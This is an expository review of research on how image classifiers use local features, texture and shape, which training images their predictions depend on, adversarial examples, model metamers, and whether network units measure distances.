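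### A classifier that cannot see arrangement

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that computes class scores for each small patch of an image separately and averages them over all patches. Rearranging the patches does not change the average, so BagNet cannot use the arrangement of large parts to classify an image.

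| Network | Widest patch seen at once | Correct label among top five guesses on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 87.6% |
| VGG-16 | whole image | 90.1% |

BagNet, using patches 33 pixels wide from images 224 pixels wide, came within three percentage points of VGG-16's accuracy, which suggests that most ImageNet photographs can be labelled without knowing how their large parts fit together. This doesn't show that ordinary networks ignore that information, so Brendel and Bethge also tested VGG-16 on photographs scrambled to keep their textures but lose their overall shapes. VGG-16 still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.4% of them.

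BagNet is a deep network, so within a patch it can combine edges into curves and curves into an eye. Its success counts against the claim that labels depend on large-scale arrangement, but not against the claims that features grow more complex in later layers or that they are built from simpler ones.

### Shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch et al., 2019) compared how people and CNNs classify images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Software created these images by repainting one picture in the style of another. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's and 22% of ResNet-50's matched the shape.

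Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, had reached a similar conclusion with silhouettes. When they disrupted the overall shape but kept the local outline, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for ordinary silhouettes. Small changes along the outline made the networks fail but caused people no difficulty.

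The bias toward texture depends partly on the training images. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer indicated the class. After training on these images, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 79% of repainted test images, compared with about 10% for a similarly trained BagNet with 9-pixel patches. A convolutional network can therefore learn to use larger shapes when small patches are not enough.

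Later work found problems with the cat-and-elephant test. The repainting covers the background as well as the object, so the texture occupies more of the image than the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background, and ordinary networks then appeared about as shape-biased as networks trained on repainted images had on the original test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also leaves out most of the networks' answers. When convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's classes instead of a short list, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

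In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs. They cut the photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

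| Viewer | Shuffled 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

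Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. Their comparison with texture is uneven because, by their measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces. The ranking differed in other fields, where networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

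The results for the 3 × 3 grid are the most relevant to arrangement, because shuffling pieces about 75 pixels wide destroys the overall layout but keeps many parts whole. Even the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy, which fits BagNet's success. But people kept 97%, and they can perceive arrangement, so high accuracy on shuffled images does not show that a network cannot. The photographs were mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence, and a single recognisable piece may have been enough to identify many of them.

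*Visual Anagrams* provides a stricter test, using pairs of pictures made from the same pieces, arranged to show a different object in each. A model that only adds up evidence from separate pieces must give both pictures the same label. Models varied widely on this test, and transformers trained without labels or with text, including DINOv2, were among the best at recognising both objects. Some current models therefore represent the arrangement of parts, even though most ImageNet photographs can be labelled without using that arrangement.

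## Which training images a prediction depends on

A network learns features such as wheels and dog heads from particular photographs, and its label for a new image may depend on a few of those photographs or on thousands. The most direct test is to train the network with and without a training image and compare the predictions. A nearest-neighbour rule's predictions would change mainly when the closest examples were removed, so the test also shows whether the training images that most affect the network's prediction are the nearest ones.

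### Memorisation and influence scores

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, defined two scores for this test. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so both scores compare how often networks are right over many training runs. The memorisation score of a training image is

P(correct on the image, trained with it) − P(correct on the image, trained without it).

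If networks label an image correctly in 90% of the training runs that include it and 20% of the runs that don't, its score is 0.7. A typical photograph of a bee scores close to 0, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other bee photographs. A mislabelled image scores close to 1, because networks can't learn its label from the rest of the training set. The influence score uses the same subtraction to measure a training image's effect on a test image. If networks label the test image correctly in 80% of the runs that include the training image and 50% of the runs that don't, the training image has an influence of 0.3 on that test image.

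Leaving out each of 50,000 images in turn would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images. Each CIFAR-100 image was in about 2,800 of the training sets and missing from about 1,200, so the same runs gave scores for every image. The scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be with the full training set, because each smaller set contains fewer substitutes for a missing image.

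On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images (36%) had a memorisation score above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3. Removing that 32% lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of randomly chosen images. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class.

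| Collection | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

The two images in a pair usually looked alike. In pairs with an influence above 0.4, they were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. In the other pairs, more than 80% of the total, the images were also very similar but mostly came from different series.

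When Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. The removed images therefore helped the network classify the test images that resembled them and few others.

Feldman had predicted this pattern in 2019. If a collection contains many rare kinds of image, a network often has only one example of a rare kind to learn from. It cannot tell that example from a mislabelled one, so it has to memorise both. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) supports the prediction with a vision transformer trained on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images. When a training penalty suppressed memorisation, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80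 training images. For larger classes, the penalty improved accuracy only sometimes. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) used the change in loss to measure memorisation of examples containing a rare digit, and all the highly memorised ones appeared exactly once in the training set.

### Datamodels and effects that add up

A training image can matter to a prediction even if its influence score is low. If either of two near-identical photographs is enough for the classifier to label a test image as it does, removing one won't change the label, but removing both may. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) therefore scores sets of training images by the information lost without them. An earlier method, the datamodel, varies thousands of images at once and estimates a weight for each.

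Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted a separate datamodel for each test image. It predicts the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class:

predicted margin = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over all training images *i* in the training set.

The formula's only input is which training images are present, not what they show. To fit it for CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small ResNets, each on a random half of the training images, and recorded every network's margin on every test image. They then chose the weights θᵢ that best predicted these margins, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

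Suppose two test images each have a margin of 3 with the full training set, and θ₀ is −2 for both. For the first, a single training image has a weight of 5, and removing it lowers the margin to −2 and makes the label wrong. For the second, a thousand training images each have a weight of 0.005. Removing any one of them has almost no effect, and the label changes only after more than 600 are removed. Influence scores would be high for the important image in the first case and close to zero for every image in the second.

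On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of 100 networks trained on the same half. This correlation was calculated across many test images, some of which are easy to classify whatever the training set, but the relation was also roughly linear for the individual images that Ilyas and colleagues plotted. They say they have little justification for why a linear formula should fit so well.

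They next used the weights to choose which images to remove, then retrained networks without them. For about half of 300 test images, removing at most 250 training images chosen for that test image, or 0.5% of the set, made the networks wrong on average. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Removing images at random had much less effect, and networks trained on random halves of the set, with 25,000 images missing, still reached about 90% accuracy. Mislabelling chosen images is more damaging than removing them, and mislabelling 35 was enough to make the networks wrong for half of the test set.

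The size of the random subsets affects how widely a datamodel spreads its weight. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a plane against a blue sky. If the subsets are large, each contains enough similar planes for the network to classify the image correctly, so no single plane seems to matter. Small subsets sometimes lack nearly all of these planes, and the datamodel then divides the effect of their absence among them. Large subsets work better for an atypical image that depends on a few examples, because small ones rarely contain those examples and the datamodel spreads the weight over unrelated images. The number of influential images found therefore depends on the subset size as well as the network.

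A minority of predictions depend on one or two look-alikes, and many others depend on tens or hundreds of training images together. Predictions for typical images probably depend on even larger groups, since for many test images the researchers found no small set whose removal changed the predicted label. The benchmarks somewhat exaggerate the role of look-alikes. For about 10% of CIFAR-10 test images, most annotators judged that at least one of the ten highest-weighted training images came from the same scene.

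### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an image from a single trained network. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics. For *n* training examples, the loss on a test image after the removal of example *z* changes by about

(1/*n*) ∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula resembles the tangent kernel, but *H*⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, since other examples resist a change there only weakly.

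The calculation is easy for a model that outputs the same number *w* for every input. With half the squared error as the loss, nine targets of 1 and one target of 2, training gives *w* = 1.1. The gradient on the example with target 2 is 1.1 − 2 = −0.9, and *H* is 1. The method therefore predicts that removing this example changes *w* by −0.09, and the true change is −0.10.

The formula assumes that the loss has only one minimum and that training has reached it, an assumption that deep networks don't meet. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a convolutional network with 2,616 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a similar small network but 0.22 for ResNet-50. For two ImageNet test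 images, it was below 0.15. Part of the disagreement may come from the retraining used to measure the actual changes. On ImageNet, training for two more epochs on all the images changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) proposed that influence functions approximate an adjustment to the trained network rather than retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that, for a network that has not converged, they estimate the effect of raising or lowering the loss on one example while keeping the weights and outputs close to those of the trained network. In leave-one-out retraining, by contrast, the network may learn different features.

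Newer approximations are more accurate or need less computation. *TRAK* treats the network as a kernel machine, compresses its gradients by random projection and combines the results from several networks. It is 100 to 1,000 times faster than comparably effective methods. *MAGIC* (2025) computes how a small change in an example's weight in the loss would affect the output through every step of training. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), MAGIC predicts the effect of removing training data nearly perfectly. It explains a single network rather than an average over training runs, and needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole training process for each test image.

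### Are the influential images the nearest ones?

Koh and Liang compared influence with pixel distance for two classifiers of dogs and fish, each trained on 900 images per class. One was a kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, and the other was Inception v3, a convolutional network, with only its last layer trained on the task. They measured how training images influenced each classifier's prediction for a photograph of a clownfish, which both labelled correctly. In the kernel machine, training images far from the photograph in pixel space had almost no influence. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction and nearby dogs mostly hurt it, as in a nearest-neighbour vote. In Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs, which would count against "fish" in such a vote.

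That comparison covers a single test image, but another of Koh and Liang's experiments also separates influence from pixel distance. For each of 591 test images that Inception had labelled correctly, they altered one training image too slightly for a person to see and retrained the network's last layer. In 57% of cases, the retrained network mislabelled the test image. The alterations were small in pixel space, where they moved the training image less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and its class mean, but large in Inception's last representation, where they moved it about as far as the average distance in that space.

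Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the largest positive datamodel weights looked like the test image and shared its class, while those with the largest negative weights looked like it but belonged to other classes. A vote among neighbours in the learned space would produce the same pattern. But when they removed training images to change predictions, it took 40 removals chosen by datamodels to change the label of a fifth of the test images, and more than 600 chosen by the best of the simpler rankings they tried. Those simpler rankings included one based on distance in a trained network's representation.

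Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, got much better results from neighbours in a different space. They took representations from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, using MoCo, and ranked the training images in each test image's class by their similarity to it. They then removed the most similar images and retrained an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-9. Removing up to 1,280 images changed the predicted label for 55% of 100 test images. Choosing the images with datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks changed it for 31%, though datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks did better than the neighbours. Mislabelling fewer than 30 neighbours changed the prediction for 47% of the test images, close to the 50% for the largest datamodels. On ImageNet, removing fewer than 130 neighbours changed the prediction for 16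 of 30 test images.

Visual similarity therefore predicts much of what a classifier depends on, even when similarity is measured using another network. But two findings by Singla and colleagues weaken this support for the distance account. Their ranking worked less well when they used representations from a network trained with labels, like the classifier itself. A likely reason is that training on labels pulls the images of a class together, so distances within the class no longer reflect how alike two images look. Their best measure also used more than plain distance. For each test image, they trained a linear classifier to separate it from all the training images of its class, which emphasises whatever is unusual about it. They then ranked the training images by their distance from the classifier's boundary.

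In the label-trained network, ranking training images by the angle between their gradients and the test image's gradient worked better than ranking them by similarity in the last representation. The gradient ranking also beat the MoCo ranking for test images whose label changed after removing fewer than 200 training images, but not overall. As a measure of distance, gradient similarity therefore fits this evidence better than closeness in the classifier's last layer.

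Neighbours are also poor at predicting the effect of arbitrary changes to the training set. This is harder than finding the few images that matter a great deal, because it requires accounting for the many that each matter a little. Singla and colleagues ranked random training subsets by the margin that each method predicted for a test image, and compared this with the ranking by actual margins. The correlation was 0.08 for an adapted version of their method and 0.56 for the largest datamodels.

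### Dependence in training and comparison at test time

An influence score measures the effect of repeating training without an image, not how the finished network processes a new input. The one-weight model that learned to double its input depends completely on its single training example, because its weight would otherwise have stayed at zero. But deleting that example after training has no effect on the model, whereas deleting a stored example from a nearest-neighbour classifier can change its next vote.

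A high memorisation score shows that the weights retain information about an image, because training on the other images alone would not lead the network to its label. The information need not be a copy of the image or a point to which the network compares new inputs. Training on the only photograph of a bobsled from an unusual angle could strengthen a feature for that angle, which would help the network classify a test image with the same feature. The influence score would be the same if the network had instead stored a point near the test image.

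A large term in a sum over training examples, such as the sum given by the representer theorem or the path kernel, also doesn't mean that removing the example would change the prediction. If the one-weight model trains on ten identical copies of its example, each copy contributes 0.6 to the output of 6 at *x* = 3. Removing one copy and retraining still gives 6, because the other nine then contribute more. For this reason, *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) measures contribution and the effect of removal separately. It computes how much each animal's photographs contribute to a learned concept, then removes all photographs of that animal and refits the probe to see whether the concept becomes harder to predict.

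Predictions depend on individual training images mostly through the learned representation, rather than through examples that the last layer stores separately. To save computing time, Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 once on all of CIFAR-100, froze its representations, and retrained only the last layer on 4,000 random subsets. Only 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen layers had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class, so the last layer could label them correctly without having seen them. Stephenson and colleagues also found, by resetting layers, that most memorisation occurs before the final layers.

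A prediction can also depend on one part of a training image, even if the rest of that image looks nothing like the new one. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) estimates which regions of the training images matter for a given prediction, and checks the estimates by masking those regions and retraining.

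## Experiments that alter inputs or activations

To study how a trained network processes a new image, researchers keep the weights fixed and change either the image or the activations inside the network. Retraining the network without some of its training images shows only which images it learned from.

### Small changes that alter the label

An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a network to give it a different label. An attack makes these changes by adjusting the pixels to raise the loss *L* that training lowered by adjusting the weights: *x* ← *x* + η ∂*L*/∂*x*. It keeps the total change below a set limit.

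Tiny changes to each pixel are enough to change a classifier's output because their effects can add up across thousands of pixels. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, and every weight is +1 or −1. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by about 31 but moves the image only 0.55 in L2 distance. In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.089 for 900 attacks on a small MNIST network and 0.0107 for 112 attacks on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs.

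A nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels is much harder to fool. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, compared it with ResNet18 networks on 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and frogs. A classifier got credit for an image only if no permitted change made its label wrong. Depending on the type of attack, the change could move each pixel value by up to 8/255 or the whole image by up to 1.74 in L2 distance, which is the length of a change that moves every pixel value by 8/255. Some of the networks had adversarial training, in which images altered by the per-pixel attack were added to the training data.

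| Classifier | Test images, no attack | Training images, L2 attack | Test images, L2 attack | Test images, per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour on pixels | 75.1% | 100% | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| ResNet18, standard training | 86.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 32.5% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training, best settings | 92.7% | 29.3% | 27.9% | 73.4% |

Standard training did unusually badly on unaltered images here, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a short proof explains its direction. If an image is 8 units from the nearest stored dog and 10 from the nearest stored frog, then after a change of length less than 1 it is still less than 9 from that dog and more than 9 from any stored frog. No change shorter than half the difference between the two distances can alter the label.

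Changes that fool a network tend to affect an image's distances to all classes similarly. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the example of a pixel that is dark in most images of both 1s and 7s. Brightening it moves the image away from the stored examples of both digits, so the nearest example often stays the same. In the MNIST experiments of *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), a nearest-neighbour classifier was still 78% accurate on altered images that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0%. Images altered to fool the nearest-neighbour classifier began to look like the wrong digit.

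Adversarial examples are therefore strong evidence that networks do not compare images by pixel distance. They do not rule out comparison in a learned space, because a small change in pixels can move an image far in a deep layer's feature space, as it did for Koh and Liang's altered training images. A vote among the nearest training examples in that layer could then change along with the network's label.

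Whether it does depends on the representation. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) ran *k*-NN on hidden activations. Fooling it took an average L2 change of 3.07 on MNIST and 2.30 on CIFAR-10, more than was needed to fool the best existing defences. They also used a network that can stretch distances by only a limited amount. A small change in the pixels can therefore cause only a limited change in the representation, so the argument about the dog and the frog also gives a guarantee in the learned space.

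### Explanations for the brittleness

Domingos proved that a trained network can be written as a sum over its training examples, and suggested that this helps explain why networks are brittle. Kernel methods in high-dimensional spaces tend to fail as an input moves away from the nearest training example, and he expected networks to fail for the same reason.

Hagai and Weiss's figures count against this explanation if distance means pixel distance. A training image starts at distance zero from a training example, so it should be harder to attack than a test image. Under attack, the nearest-neighbour rule classified 100% of training images and 53% of test images correctly, but the standard network scored 13.5% on both. Domingos could reply that the relevant distance is between gradients, and that a small change in pixels may change the gradients greatly. That may be true, but the theorem does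 not explain why only some small changes have this effect, and explaining that requires knowing what the network responds to.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and others suggested that images contain patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label in ordinary photographs, and that tiny changes can add or remove these patterns. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes their main experiment, in which they trained a network only on adversarial examples. In a simplified version, birds altered so that a network labels them "bicycle" get the label "bicycle", and altered bicycles get the label "bird". A person would call every label wrong, yet a new network trained on such images performed well on unaltered test images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the labeled class.

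This experiment separates learned features from pixel distance especially clearly. On the simplified training set, a nearest-neighbour rule on pixels would tend to match a real bicycle with an altered bicycle and label it "bird". The new network classifies the bicycle correctly because it has learned from the faint pattern instead of the overall appearance.

Predictive patterns cannot explain every adversarial example. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also describes work by Justin Gilmer and others on artificial data with two classes, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. A network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million random ones. But its boundary was an ellipsoid with most axes too short or too long, so some points on the spheres were on the wrong side. In a high-dimensional space, a classifier can be right almost everywhere and still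 have errors that an attacker can find.

More recent work points to superposition, in which the same units represent several features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains how such features can disturb one another. If feature *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and direction **v**ᵢ, of length 1, then reading off feature *j* gives

*a*ⱼ + Σ_(*i*≠*j*) *a*ᵢ (**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ).

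Interference in the reading of feature *j* is the sum of every other feature's strength times its overlap with *j*. It usually stays small because most features are absent from any one photograph. But an attacker who activates 100 unrelated features at strength 0.1, each overlapping feature *j* by 0.1, adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as if feature *j* were fully present. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and ResNet18 and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

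These explanations are compatible with one another and with writing the network as a kernel machine. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis, 2022) split the tangent kernel into separate features and found some that were useful for classification but easy to disrupt. Brittleness therefore does not show that a network classifies inputs by comparing them with training examples.

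Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity for human vision as well as for artificial networks. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained networks to resist small changes to images, then searched for larger changes that would still fool them. Changes with an L2 length of up to 30 also altered how people classified the images, although two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Random changes of length 30 had no effect on people.

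### Different images with matching activations

Model metamers are images with very different pixels that produce almost the same activations in a network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made them by starting from random noise and using gradient descent to change its pixels until the activations in a chosen layer matched those for a photograph. They kept a metamer only if the match was much closer than for random pairs of training images and the network gave it the same label as the photograph. When one layer matches, all later layers match too, because their activations are computed from that layer's.

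Feather and colleagues tested ten image networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. In each of the two experiments, about 20 people sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Their accuracy fell as the matched layer got deeper and was close to chance at the last layers. Many of those metamers looked like noise, although the networks recognised them as well as they recognised the photographs. Networks trained without labels had the same problem.

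In 2019 Jacobsen and colleagues constructed a related kind of image using networks that can run backwards. They combined one image's class scores with the rest of another image's final representation, then computed the image that would produce this combination. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. They called this insensitivity to visible content excessive invariance.

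These results show that images with very different pixels can get the same label, whereas adversarial examples get different labels despite a small pixel difference. Both rule out plain pixel distance as the basis for classification, but these results do not rule out distance in a learned space. If a noise image and a photograph of a dog have the same representation in a layer, they also have the same nearest neighbours there, so a neighbour vote and a linear classifier will each label both images "dog". Two images can therefore be close in a learned space without looking alike.

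The hierarchy account predicts that layers discard information, as they do with small deformations. But if a noise-like image can fully reproduce the response of a network's late layers to a dog, the features behind that response are not simply ears and snouts as people see them. Names such as "dog head" describe how a unit responds to photographs and may not describe what an image must contain to activate it.

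Much of the mismatch is specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised a network's metamers better when other networks recognised them better. Changes to training or architecture made metamers from late layers more recognisable, but people still found them much harder to recognise than photographs for every network tested. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) notes that earlier work traces these peculiarities to the training images and the architecture.

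In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) measured which changes to photographs people fail to notice. They altered the photographs step by step along directions taken from an early, a middle and a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50, adjusting each step to the viewer's previous answers. Viewers saw the original and the altered version for a fifth of a second each, then said which one a third picture matched. They were less sensitive to changes based on early-layer features than to changes based on late-layer features. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network matches human vision less well at the early stages. This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' earlier result, because Feather's participants named the object, whereas Kamao's viewers judged whether two pictures looked the same.

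### Can a single unit measure distance?

Altering a network's activations can test claims about what its units compute. Olah, for example, did this with InceptionV1's unit for right-facing heads. Researchers who run such experiments usually assume that a high activation means a feature is present. *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (Oursland, 2024) proposes instead that a unit measures how far its input is from a learned reference, so a value near zero means a match.

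The proposal rests on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a cloud of data, relative to how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. For a cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

√((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

With only one coordinate, this distance is |*x* − μ|/σ, the number of standard deviations between *x* and the mean. For example, if a measurement of an image has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4, a value of 58 is at a distance of 2. A unit with weight 0.25 and constant −12.5 computes the same distance if it takes the absolute value of its weighted sum, since |0.25 × 58 − 12.5| = 2.

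| Input | Mahalanobis distance | Absolute-value unit | ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 58 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Most networks use ReLU units, which output 0 both for an exact match and for every input on one side of it. Oursland therefore treats the whole zero-output region as the unit's reference. Adding the outputs of two ReLU units with opposite signs gives the absolute value, since |*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*).

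When inputs have many coordinates, one unit measures distance along only one direction. If the unit in the example also received a second input with a weight of zero, its output would indicate a perfect match for both (50, 50) and (50, 5,000). Measuring the full Mahalanobis distance requires one unit per direction and a step to combine their outputs.

The link to Mahalanobis distance is exact, but it holds for any weights, including random ones. A unit that computes |3*x* + 6| measures distance from a mean of −2 with a standard deviation of 1/3, whether or not the data contain such a cluster. Experiments are needed to determine whether training places these means at meaningful points.

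Even if it does, the references are learned values, not stored training images, so Oursland's proposal does not support the claim that a network compares a new image with individual examples. The proposal is also compatible with the hierarchy account, because distance from a reference can be a feature that later layers combine.

### Scaling, capping and shifting activations

*Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2024) tested the proposal on MNIST, using networks with one hidden layer of either ReLU or absolute-value units. After training, Oursland altered each hidden unit's weighted sum before the activation function and measured accuracy on the training images, averaged over 20 runs. Some alterations multiplied the sums by a factor or capped them at a maximum, which was meant to disrupt large values. Others shifted the sums by a percentage of each unit's range, which was meant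 to disrupt the small values that would signal a match.

| Alteration | ReLU network | Absolute-value network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Scaled to 1% | 75.33% | 94.76% |
| Scaled to 10% | 98.10% | 99.98% |
| Scaled to 1,000% | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Capped at 50% of the maximum | 98.14% | 99.60% |
| Capped at 10% of the maximum | 87.56% | 71.05% |
| Shifted by −3% of the range | 98.13% | 97.86% |
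| Shifted by +2% of the range | 98.14% | 98.85% |
| Shifted by +10% of the range | 96.31% | 81.40% |
| Shifted by +25% of the range | 81.60% | 23.43% |

Oursland reports that scaling the activations to between 10% and 200% of their original values left accuracy steady. Shifting the activations reduced accuracy once the shift exceeded about 3% downward or 2% upward in the ReLU network, or 1% in either direction in the absolute-value network. Oursland concludes that both networks rely mainly on distance.

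The steadiness of accuracy under scaling hardly supports this conclusion. Each class score is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs plus a constant. With both activation functions, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so scaling changes the weighted sums but not the constants. Suppose the weighted sums for two classes are 6 and 4, and their constants are 0 and 0.1. The first class wins by 6 to 4.1. It still wins at 1,000% (60 to 40.1) and at 10% (0.6 to 0.5), and loses only at 1% (0.06 to 0.14), where the difference between the constants exceeds the difference between the weighted sums. The result would be the same if high activations meant that a feature was present. The effect of the constants would also explain why accuracy fell at 1% but not at 1,000%, a drop that Oursland considered hard to explain.

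Shifts, by contrast, do not change all class scores in proportion. If each unit shifts up by 10% of its range and stays active, a class's score changes by 10% of the sum of its output weights, each multiplied by its unit's range. A class with a sum of 20 gains 2, while a class with a sum of −5 loses 0.5. If the units detect strokes, a positive shift also activates detectors for strokes that are not in the image. Sensitivity to shifts is therefore expected under either reading.

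Capping activations is a better test, since it removes differences between large values and leaves small ones unchanged. Capping at half the maximum did little harm, so the exact size of the largest activations was not very important. But a stroke detector capped at half its maximum can still indicate that a stroke is present. Capping at 10% of the maximum did considerable harm, so the networks also used differences among values above that level.

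The statistics do not settle the matter. The text describes the variation between 10% and 200% as not significant, but the appendix gives a *p*-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for the ReLU network at 10%. It also lists *p*-values below 10⁻¹⁵ for unaltered networks, although comparing a network with itself should show no difference.

In a published review of the paper, Valle (2025) asked for clearer definitions of distance, intensity and the three alterations. For example, the paper's formula implies 784 hidden units, but its code uses 128. Valle also doubted that results from a single hidden layer extend to modern deep networks. Oursland acknowledges that the experiments cannot rule out intensity without a precise definition of it. No independent replication appears to have been published.

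### Networks built to output distances

A follow-up, *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2025), tested networks that had to use either the intensity or the distance reading. Oursland added a second activation function after the output layer so that no class output could be negative. The correct class had to have the largest output in the intensity versions and, because of a sign change, the smallest in the distance versions. If networks naturally measure distance, the distance versions should do better.

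| Activation function | Ordinary network | Intensity version | Distance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 96.62% | 56.31% | 96.46% |
| Absolute value | 95.87% | 95.95% | 92.25% |

These are average test accuracies on MNIST over 20 runs. The text gives slightly different figures for some versions, but the pattern is the same. The ReLU results fit the prediction, but the absolute-value results contradict it. Oursland describes the overall results as more complex than expected.

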